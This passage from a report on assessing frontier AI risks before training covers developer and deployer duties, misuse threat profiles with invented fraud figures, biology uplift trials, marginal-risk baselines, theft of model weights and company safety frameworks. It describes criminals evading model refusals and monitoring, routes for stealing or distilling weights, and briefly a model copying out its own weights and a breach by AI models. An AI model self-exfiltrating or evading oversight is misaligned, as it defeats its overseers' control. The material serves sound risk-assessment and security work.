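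Others think that deployers, the organisations that put a general-purpose model to use, should assess those effects, because developers can't foresee before training how people will use it. A hospital, for example, knows its patients and the law that applies to it, while the developer may not know that the hospital is a customer. NIST acknowledges part of this problem, noting that people in charge of one stage of an AI system's life often can't fully see or control the others. A team that tries to assess every conceivable effect may also have too little time left for the few that could kill thousands of people.

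The disagreement is also political. The online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) carries a notice that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST says it is revising the framework. A developer that relied only on the revised text might not be prompted to consider false messages about polling stations or the energy a training run uses, even though those effects would be just as foreseeable as before.

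Deployers can't map every effect, because some are invisible to them. In the hiring example, each employer saw an ordinary error rate, and only someone who knew that all ten used the same model could have spotted the problem. Deployers also have no say in the training data. When the developer's own staff use the model before release, the developer is the deployer.

Barrett and colleagues sensibly suggest dividing the work so that each organisation takes on the tasks for which it has substantially better information, ability or opportunity to act than others. For the example model, the developer would test whether error rates differ between groups, look for failures that could affect many customers at once, and study what happens in very long conversations. A hospital would check whether the agent suits its own patients and staff. The developer could also publish its forecasts of effects on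 jobs so that governments and employers could prepare.

The developer should therefore map the whole range of effects, but it doesn't need to study them all in the same depth. A few sentences may be enough for an effect that is mild or that a deployer can handle better. The developer should spend more time on effects that are severe or that it can still prevent by changing the training plan. When it leaves an effect to deployers, it has to tell them, or each side may assume the other has dealt with it. The division of responsibilities is still unsettled in practice. In November 2026, after a workshop, NIST listed clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work on AI incidents.

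## How are misuse cases written and weighed?

A misuse case starts with a threat profile and ends with an estimate of how much harm the model would add. The estimate usually comes from multiplying four numbers: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. Crime statistics and controlled trials can supply some of these numbers. Experts have to guess the rest, and people disagree about how far to trust the result.

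### A threat profile for fraud

A threat profile describes the actor, the chain of tasks, the help the model gives with each task, and the harm. Fraud isn't in the first version of the example model's taxonomy, but it is an obvious addition because the model can work for days. All the numbers in this profile are invented.

The actors are 200 criminal groups that steal from mid-sized companies by posing as their suppliers. Each group has a few members who want money and little risk of arrest. They would use the public version of the model through accounts in false names, so they would have to get around its refusals and the developer's monitoring.

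The chain has four tasks. Each percentage in the table is the share of attempts that get through a task, out of those that reach it.

| Task | Without the model | Where the model helps | With the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a company and learn which suppliers it pays | 50% | Hardly at all, because the groups already have good search tools | 50% |
| Pose convincingly as a supplier | 20% | It writes well in any language and can keep up a correspondence for weeks | 30% |
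| Get past the company's payment checks | 40% | Hardly at all, because this depends on the company's procedures | 40% |
| Move the money before a bank freezes it | 50% | Hardly at all, because the groups need accounts and people | 50% |
| All four | 2% | | 3% |

The harm is an average loss of $1 million per successful fraud. The company bears most of it, but the real supplier may go unpaid for months and the employee who approved the payment may lose their job.

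The developer should also note where each number came from, because a percentage from a bank's records deserves more trust than one somebody suggested in a meeting.

### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a step that stops most attackers. If it stops nearly all of them, a model's help with another step matters little. Suppose companies start phoning suppliers on a known number before changing any bank details, and the share of attempts that pass the checks falls from 40% to 4%. With the model's help, a group would then succeed 0.3% of the time. Even if the model made every impersonation perfect, the success rate would be only 1%, half the rate before the model existed.

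NIST likewise says that existing controls, such as limits on access to dangerous materials, may affect the real risk of misuse in general much more than the model does.

A small group planning a biological attack, for example, would need knowledge, materials and practical skill. A model can help with knowledge and planning, and perhaps with working out why an experiment failed, but it can't supply the materials or do the work by hand. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes practical skill as one of the main barriers for novices. It adds that biological materials are naturally abundant, so governments can't control them as they control the material for nuclear weapons. If models weaken the skill barrier, few other barriers may remain.

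Attacks on computer networks have fewer physical steps, so an AI agent could help with nearly every step. The remaining obstacles are mostly the victim's defences and the difficulty of getting paid without getting caught.

Experts can also be wrong about which step is the bottleneck. In Active Site's laboratory trial, the planners expected growing cells to be hard without a teacher, but more than half of the novices managed it using only the internet. Other tasks were much harder than expected. A developer can reduce this problem by testing most of the chain at once, as in the threat simulations the Frontier Model Forum describes, because the test doesn't depend on picking the right bottleneck.

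### Marginal risk, with numbers

To find the marginal risk of fraud, the developer calculates the expected loss with and without the model and takes the difference. The formula is

expected annual loss = groups × attempts per group × chance of success × loss per success

| | Groups | Attempts per group | Chance of success | Loss per success | Annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 200 | 5 | 2% | $1 million | $20 million |
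| More attempts succeed | 200 | 5 | 3% | $1 million | $30 million |
| More succeed, and 100 new groups join | 300 | 5 | 3% | $1 million | $45 million |

The marginal risk is $25 million a year. An assessor who considered only the success rate would have put it at $10 million.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk as an absolute amount, because percentages can mislead. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Fraud losses in this example more than double, but a 1% rise in a crime that costs $10 billion a year would add four times as much in losses.

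The new groups and the higher success rate deserve equal credit for the growth, since each input has grown by half. The table shows the groups adding $15 million and the success rate $10 million only because it lists the success rate first. Listing the groups first would swap the two amounts. Comparing the logarithms of the factors by which the inputs grew is a fair way to share out the credit. If the number of groups had doubled to 400, it would account for 63% of the growth and the success rate for 37%.

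The developer can't know any of these numbers exactly, so it should give each one a range. The last column shows the annual loss as one input varies across its range while the others stay at their middle values.

| Input, with the model in use | Low | Middle | High | Annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 200 | 300 | 450 | $30 million to $68 million |
| Chance of success | 2.25% | 3% | 4% | $34 million to $60 million |
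| Attempts per group | 4 | 5 | 6.25 | $36 million to $56 million |
| Loss per success | $0.8 million | $1 million | $1.25 million | $36 million to $56 million |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of groups, so the developer should study that first. For example, it could look at how many new groups appeared the last time fraud became easier.

Multiplying all the low values gives $14 million and multiplying all the high values gives $141 million. That range is too wide, because four independent inputs will rarely all be extreme in the same direction. The usual solution is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the annual loss has a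 90% chance of being between $25 million and $81 million. The average is $48 million, a little above the middle estimate, because the high results are further from the middle than the low ones.

The errors may not be independent. A model that is unexpectedly good at fraud would raise the success rate and also attract more groups, which would make the true range wider. To find the marginal risk, the simulation should calculate the loss with and without the model in each round, using the same loss per success for both.

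### Trials of how much a model helps

An uplift trial can measure a model's effect on the chance of success by comparing people who have AI models with people who have only the internet. Most published trials concern biology, and some are very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including these four.

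| Study | People | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory | No evidence that the model helped |
| Pilot trial, 2025 | 10 | Laboratory | The AI group did better, but the trial was too small to settle anything |
| Computer tasks, 2026 | 57 | Computer | Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate |
| Active Site, 2026 | 153 | Laboratory | No significant difference in how many finished |

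The comparison also lists a controlled trial that measured a 2.53-fold gain for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.

The Active Site trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report that so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. After the trial, the team therefore combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly lowered people's chance of success or more than doubled it. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. But its members came to think less of the models over the weeks, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful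 resource.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports the trial with the much larger gain. Ten people with no scientific background answered written questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did longer tasks, usually one each. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from the two trials that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

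A developer should therefore use different figures for different steps of a threat profile. The computer trial is relevant to planning and analysis, and the Active Site trial to laboratory work. Even among planning steps, the factor of 4.16 can't apply to all of them, because the success rate of a step that already succeeds half the time can at most double.

People also disagree about whether these trials study the right participants. *LLMs Didn't Help Novices Build Viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that experts will get dangerous help from models before novices do, so a trial showing that novices benefit gives a late warning. The members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult and whoever sent anthrax through the US mail in 2001 were not novices. This is a good reason to write a separate profile for people with some training who lack one piece of knowledge, and to run trials with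 them. Trials with novices are still useful because novices vastly outnumber trained biologists, so even a tiny success rate could matter.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, partly because people will probably get better at using AI. However, the team provided the laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Trials of this kind also don't measure how many people would attempt an attack, which was the most uncertain input in the fraud example.

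### Quantitative models of cyber misuse

SaferAI, a research organisation, has tried to estimate all four inputs for cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models, with attackers ranging from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to a powerful state's spies. Each model has the same structure as the fraud calculation and gives the expected damage in dollars per year. The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each stage.

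The team first used crime data, case studies and specialists' judgement to estimate the damage without useful AI. It then asked how each input would change if attackers had a model that could do particular tasks from two tests, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find.

For ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine cybersecurity experts made estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. Modeling one scenario this way can require 50 estimates from each expert, so the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts for the other scenarios. A human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

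The AI available in autumn 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Email fraud by amateurs had the largest proportional increase. The input that contributed most to the increase varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. Human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success.

Several of these results are fragile. In the ransomware scenario, where the team could compare human and simulated experts, the humans' estimate of the increase was in some cases more than ten times as large. In two scenarios the estimated damage fell when attackers got AI, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original data and so left out the worst outcomes. The email fraud result is also weak because neither test measures the ability to deceive people. The team acknowledges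 this gap and advises against using its exact numbers to make decisions.

### Entering a forecast for an untrained model

SaferAI's risk models start from a test score, so a developer can use them before training by entering a forecast score. Murray and colleagues designed them to accept a range of possible scores, each with a probability. The range matters because damage can grow faster than ability.

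Suppose the developer of the example model builds a test of long, deceptive correspondence and forecasts three possible results. For each result, experts estimate how many groups would attempt fraud and how often they would succeed. Each group still makes five attempts a year, and each success still costs $1 million.

| Forecast test result | Probability | Groups | Chance of success | Annual loss |
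|---|---|---|---|---|
| No better than the predecessor | 30% | 200 | 2% | $20 million |
| Somewhat better | 50% | 300 | 3% | $45 million |
| Much better | 20% | 500 | 5% | $125 million |

Weighting each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of $53.5 million, compared with $45 million from the middle forecast alone. Almost half of the expected loss comes from the outcome with a one-in-five chance. A developer that entered only its best guess would leave this outcome out, even though it is the one the developer most needs to prepare for.

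The calculation can't go beyond the hardest task on the test. The SaferAI team's highest setting represents a model that can reliably do everything in Cybench and BountyBench. If the example model might be well above that level, the developer needs a harder test and new estimates from the experts. The developer also has to separate uncertainty about how well the model will score from uncertainty about what a given score means for crime. Testing the finished model will settle only the first.

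### Are the numbers worth having?

Critics say that multiplying guesses together produces another guess that only looks more impressive. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in the GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that a model's total risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare, depend on circumstances and leave little evidence to learn from. The Active Site trial shows how far off informed guesses can be. When planning it, the team assumed that 18.8% of people would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. A misuse model built on those figures would have overestimated the success rate without AI almost threefold and predicted that AI would double it, which did not happen. Outside forecasters' estimates were also much too high.

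Waiting for more evidence hardly helps in estimating the chance of very rare events. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of a certain attack at 0.1% a year and another at 1%. The chance of no attack in ten years is about 99% if the first is right and 90% if the second is, so a decade without one would be weak evidence for either estimate over the other, even though they differ by a factor of ten.

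Defenders reply that decisions about risk always involve guesses, and that leaving them unstated is worse. A developer that calls a risk "low" has also made assumptions about how many attackers there are and how often they would succeed, but nobody can check those assumptions. Murray and colleagues argue that experts can use published numbers to find exactly where they disagree. They add that capability thresholds alone can't show how much a safeguard reduces the risk.

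Another defence comes from terrorism insurance. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes a yearly exercise in which the US Treasury invents a detailed attack and asks insurers to estimate their losses. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malicious software disables a large cloud provider. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and the whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI disasters. They think it would be useful even if the estimates were rough, because it would make people think about countermeasures.

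The comparison helps with estimating the size of losses but not their likelihood, because the Treasury asks only what an attack would cost if it happened. Likelihood is the part of AI risk models that critics distrust most. Insurers also don't bear the extreme losses alone, since the government pays most of the cost above a certain level. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers still lack the data on the frequency and size of losses that they need to price AI risks, and recommends a national database of AI incidents to provide it.

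The numbers are more useful for some crimes than others, because a developer can check an estimate of fraud within a year or two but not one of a biological catastrophe. Some conclusions hold even when the inputs are uncertain. In the fraud example, phoning suppliers cuts the loss by 90% whether there are 200 groups or 450. But if the developer had promised to keep annual losses below $50 million, it couldn't tell from its range of $25 million to $81 million whether losses would stay under that limit. Rough estimates are good for choosing between safeguards and deciding what to study next, but they are poor evidence that a severe risk is below a fixed limit.

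### The baseline problem

The $20 million starting figure in the fraud example includes losses from fraud that groups already commit with the model's predecessor and rivals' models. Suppose losses would be $12 million in a world without modern AI. The example model's marginal risk is $25 million compared with today, but AI as a whole would have added $33 million. Both figures are correct, and a developer could report only the smaller one.

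The gap grows over time. If each new model raises fraud losses by 15%, no single increase looks alarming, but losses double from $20 million to $40 million after five models and reach $81 million after ten. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in total risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about whether they compare a model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. SaferAI's cyber risk models use a baseline without modern AI, so their increases include the help that attackers already get from existing AI.

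The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives a sensible reason to compare a model with what people can already get. A model that only copies cheap, widely available abilities adds very little risk, and strict safeguards on it would inconvenience honest users while criminals used other tools. But the framework also cautions that a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm a model with public weights could do later, because other people can train it further and weaken its protections.

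Comparing a model with competitors' models causes more trouble. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks made this comparison in some form: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival had released a similarly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to judge that relaxing them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, say publicly that it had relaxed them, and remain more protective than the rival.

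That is safe only if the company knows how capable the rival's model is and how well its safeguards work, and companies seldom publish enough for others to tell. Even if the company judges both correctly, the total risk may rise. Harmful health advice, for example, reaches more people when a second popular model starts giving it, and criminals can combine two models with different strengths. If one company relaxes its safeguards by mistake, others may cite that as their reason for doing the same.

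A more basic objection is that marginal risk can make a terrible contribution look small. *Marginal Risk is BS* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a case with three developers who each pose an independent 80% risk. If that means an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does so is 99.2%. Without the third developer it would be 96%, so the third adds only 3.2 percentage points. Each of the three could claim the same small marginal risk while having an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe.

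The example model's developer should therefore report its marginal risk against both baselines and also estimate the total risk. It should set an absolute limit on the total and keep that limit unchanged when rivals release new models. If the limit were $40 million in total fraud losses, the fifth of those 15% increases would exceed it, although that increase is no larger in percentage terms than the first. One developer can't enforce such a limit alone, because its rivals' models add to the same total. Few companies seem close to meeting this standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every company it reviewed a score below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate in terms that outsiders could verify.

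## What if the model's weights are stolen?

The criminals in the fraud example used the model through the developer's servers, so they had to get past the model's refusals and the developer's monitoring. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on other computers, where the developer can't see the requests, and can train it further until it stops refusing them. The developer can't cut off the thief's access or take the copy back. The taxonomy therefore needs separate entries for theft, and for these the developer should estimate the harm the model could do with no safeguards.

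Running a stolen model is also far cheaper than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens for running a model. At the ratio of data to parameters used earlier, the example model would have 2.9 trillion parameters, which take up 5.8 terabytes at two bytes each. The weights would fit on a large portable drive, and a few dozen rented AI chips could run the model.

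A model's weights can be stolen as soon as the developer saves the first checkpoint. An early checkpoint is weaker than the finished model, but nobody has trained it to refuse anything yet. Security that is ready only in time for release leaves months of checkpoints exposed, so it has to be in place before training starts. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing news reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

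### Attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then described five security levels, each meant to stop the matching class of attacker and all less capable ones.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
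| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Approval by several people, software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of the weights while the model runs |
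| 5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network |

Insiders have much less money and expertise than a crime syndicate, but they already have access. RAND groups the two because they take similar investment to defend against.

RAND lists 38 routes an attacker could take to the weights, in nine groups. They include unpatched software, stolen passwords, bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. One $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Spending more to defend one route doesn't make up for neglecting another. For example, strong encryption of the main copy is little help if a researcher has left a second copy on a poorly protected server.

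A limit on how fast data can leave makes a large model slow to steal. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, copying 5.8 terabytes takes about 13 hours. At a hundredth of that speed it takes 54 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice. A thief who first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would still need 13 days. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and severely hamper legitimate work.

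The experts largely agreed on the first two levels and disagreed most about the top two. Some believed that level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

### What developers have promised

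METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found measures to secure the weights in 11 of the 12 policies companies had published by December 2025. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, for example, was meant to protect against most attempts at theft by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Google DeepMind used security levels in line with RAND's. It recommended level 2 for models that reach its first thresholds for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It recommended level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research, but said the whole field would have to adopt that level.

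Level 2 seems too low for a model that helps people build weapons. RAND's level 2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system with that level of security. Neither Anthropic's standard nor Google DeepMind's level 2 would cover a targeted operation by a capable state. Both are also goals, and publishing them doesn't prove that the companies have met them. In a separate study of security rules for the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries, RAND lists compliance checks and enforcement among four essentials.

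RAND has since extended its work to research secrets, such as a more efficient training method. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the five levels to these secrets and lists 44 ways to steal them, including listening to former employees and looking over somebody's shoulder. A thief has to move terabytes to steal the weights but can learn a good research idea in a short conversation. Research secrets are also at risk before the first checkpoint exists, so the developer needs to protect them earlier than the weights.

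RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design for data centres that run finished models, with strictly separated systems and links that carry data in only one direction. These centres wouldn't protect checkpoints during training. RAND says developers could build them now with proven technology, but the software would be fixed and the connections limited, so it recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

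### NIST's practices and the EU Code

In Practice 3.1, NIST asks developers to estimate the risk of theft using the threat profiles they have already written. Developers consider who might want the model, including malicious employees and employees working with an outsider, and how skilled those people are. Developers also compare their security with government standards and, where relevant, have a red team try to break in.

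In Practice 3.2, NIST suggests protecting the weights by limiting access to them, requiring two people for sensitive actions and guarding against large transfers of data. As mentioned earlier, it also advises adjusting or halting development if the risk of theft rises.

NIST doesn't say how low the risk must be before training starts, so the developer should choose a test in advance. The developer could put a 5.8-terabyte dummy file where the first checkpoint will go and pay outside experts to try to copy it. RAND includes attempts to copy the weights among its level 4 measures. Because this test uses a dummy file, the developer can run it before the model exists and postpone training if the experts succeed.

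Commitment 6 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to secure a model for its whole life, until they publish the weights or securely delete them. Each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that names the kinds of attacker it is defending against. The goal must take account of the model's expected capabilities as well as its current ones, so a forecast of strong cyber capabilities should lead to a stricter goal before anyone can test the model.

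The Code's measures for unreleased weights include a register of every device that holds a copy, encryption, and background checks on people who might be able to read them. It counts a model copying out its own weights as an insider threat, and calls for sandboxes to prevent it. Companies may phase in the measures as the model becomes more capable, which is risky if capabilities jump between two checkpoints.

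### Three thefts of the example model

The developer could add these three scenarios to its taxonomy.

| Scenario | Actor | Timing | Likely use | Decision to change before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of a checkpoint | An engineer in debt, who sells it to a ransomware gang | Two months before release | Attacks on companies' networks | How many people can copy a checkpoint |
| Espionage | A foreign intelligence agency | It enters through a supplier before training and copies the finished weights during staff use | Spying, cyberattacks and its own AI research | Which data centre to use, and when to start |
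| Copying through outputs | A rival company with thousands of accounts | The months after release | A competing model, perhaps with public weights | Which biology papers to leave out |

The engineer has access as part of the job, so strong passwords don't help. The developer can keep the raw files away from nearly everyone and let researchers use the model through software that won't release the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Cutting access will be easier before researchers rely on it for their daily work. The gang might also have to post-train the checkpoint to make it a good agent, which would delay its attacks.

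The intelligence agency would try to hide the theft. RAND notes that most long-running intrusions by advanced attackers last years before anyone discovers them. NIST's advice to halt when the developer learns of a higher risk is therefore little help, because the developer may never learn of the theft. Level 4 protection can require changes to the data centre, and some advanced measures take years. If the centre won't be ready, the developer can delay the run, train a less dangerous model, or record its decision to accept the risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them, so the agency could still benefit after the model was out of date.

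A rival can imitate a model without access to its weights by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. A related technique, model extraction, uses carefully chosen questions to work out the weights. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used it to recover one layer from each of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. RAND lists both techniques as attack routes, but its experts were very unsure how well attacks specific to AI would work.

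The developer can limit how much each account uses the model and look for suspicious patterns of questions. This slows the rival down, but the developer still has to answer paying customers. Refusals offer some protection, since the rival can't copy an answer that the model won't give. The rival could still copy the model's general skill at planning and troubleshooting, then add its own biology data. Leaving the most hazardous papers out of the training data reduces the dangerous knowledge that the rival can copy.

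### Do open-weight models make theft less harmful?

A thief gains less if similar models are free to download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the leading closed models. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. People can easily remove the safeguards from open-weight models too. If marginal risk is what matters, stealing a leading closed model might therefore add to the danger for only about three months. The EU Code reflects a version of this argument by exempting a model from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than one that anyone can download.

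But the gap seems to be wider in cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on cyber tests in October 2026, compared with an average of four months on general ability in the first part of the year. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did relatively worse on AISI's longer exercises than on its narrow tasks. This matters for the example model, which its developer is building to work for days.

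Public tests may also make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can train their models for tests they have seen.

The size of the gap has a large effect on the estimated harm. Suppose 200 people can copy the checkpoint in the first scenario, and each has a 1-in-4,000 chance of selling it. The chance that somebody does so is then about 5%. Suppose also that for each month the stolen model is ahead of open-weight models, the gang can do an extra $10 million of damage a month. With a three-month lead, the extra damage starts at $30 million a month and falls steadily to zero as open-weight models catch up. The total is

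extra harm = ½ × $10 million × (months of lead)² = $45 million

A longer lead increases both the damage done each month and the number of months the damage lasts. The expected harm is the total harm multiplied by the chance of a sale.

| When the engineer sells | Lead over open models | Extra harm if sold | Expected harm, 200 people with access (5%) | Expected harm, 20 people (0.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
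| On release day, general gap | 3 months | $45 million | $2.3 million | $0.2 million |
| Two months before release, general gap | 5 months | $125 million | $6.3 million | $0.6 million |
| Two months before release, cyber gap | 9 months | $405 million | $20.3 million | $2.0 million |

If cutting the number of people with access costs $4 million, it isn't worth it in the first row, where it prevents only about $2 million of expected harm. It is worth it in the second row, and in the third it prevents about $18 million. The third row is most relevant to a ransomware gang that buys a checkpoint before release. The calculation leaves out the developer's commercial losses, which are another reason to restrict access.

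A few months' lead may be especially valuable to attackers. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. Criminals can therefore already do a lot without stealing a model, and they can do a lot of damage in the short time before defenders install a fix. With a stolen model that is months ahead, a gang could look for flaws that defenders' own tools can't find yet.

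Defenders also benefit from open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the breach by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos seems right about hospitals, many of which are slow to update their equipment. Defenders also can't use a stolen model, so a secret theft helps only the attacker.

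The developer shouldn't assume that the cyber gap also applies to biology, particularly since it is adding biology data that open-weight models may lack. It should compare the predecessor with the best open-weight model on each dangerous capability, update that comparison regularly, and choose its security level based on the most dangerous lead it expects the new model to have. A smaller gap doesn't always mean less risk. If open-weight developers are catching up by copying closed models' outputs, the third scenario is already happening, and it is making the first two look less harmful.

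## Do developers assess before training, and does it change what they do?

Developers' published safety policies contain little about the time before a training run. Most of the duties in them begin once tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. For safety reasons, OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 and held back its largest planned run. But incidents and test results prompted those decisions, and there seems to be no public case in which a forecast alone stopped a frontier run.

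### Duties that begin with a test result

A frontier safety framework is a company's policy for dealing with severe risks. METR compared the 12 frameworks published by December 2025 and found that they typically called for tests during training, before deployment and after deployment. A developer could follow a policy like that without writing anything down before training.

| Company | What triggers stronger safeguards | Conditions for halting development |
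|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model reaches a capability threshold | Yes |
| OpenAI | A model reaches the "High" level (safeguards before release) or the "Critical" level (safeguards during development) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a "Critical Capability Level" | Yes |
| Meta | A model reaches a risk threshold | Yes |
| Amazon | Tests show that a model has crossed a threshold | No |

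Eight of the 12 companies had conditions for halting development. Amazon, xAI and Naver had conditions only for halting deployment, and Cohere had neither.

All five companies in the table wait for a model to reach a certain level before requiring action. The forecast gave the example model about a 9% chance of succeeding on half of the break-in tasks. If its developer had set the threshold at 50%, this kind of policy would require nothing until a checkpoint succeeded on half of the tasks, and by then the checkpoint's weights would already need the stronger security.

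OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* requires some safeguards earlier, while a model is still in development. A "High" model needs suitable security controls at that stage, and a "Critical" model needs other safeguards as well, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. However, OpenAI must first find that the model has reached one of these levels. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU law, applies later still. Its risk assessment covers released models and, only in some cases, models that staff use.

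In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that if one of its models needed stronger security than the company had, it would not train a model of equal or greater ability until that security was ready. In the third version, adopted in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if safeguards were not ready.

The frameworks are often vague about who decides, though OpenAI's is fairly clear. A group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. So the people who approve a run are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

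### How outsiders score the frameworks

In December 2025, SaferAI scored the same 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives quotations and reasons for each company's score on each criterion, so that companies can see what to fix.

Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The team also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the 12 companies on each criterion.

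| Area | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Total | 18% | 54% |

The low marks for identifying risks matter most for a risk taxonomy. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. They named categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks in advance but didn't describe how they would find others. Such a developer might plan well for the first few rows of the example model's taxonomy but miss the risk of agents keeping shop prices high.

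The team also found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major steps such as pausing development. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive role resembling a chief risk officer. Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

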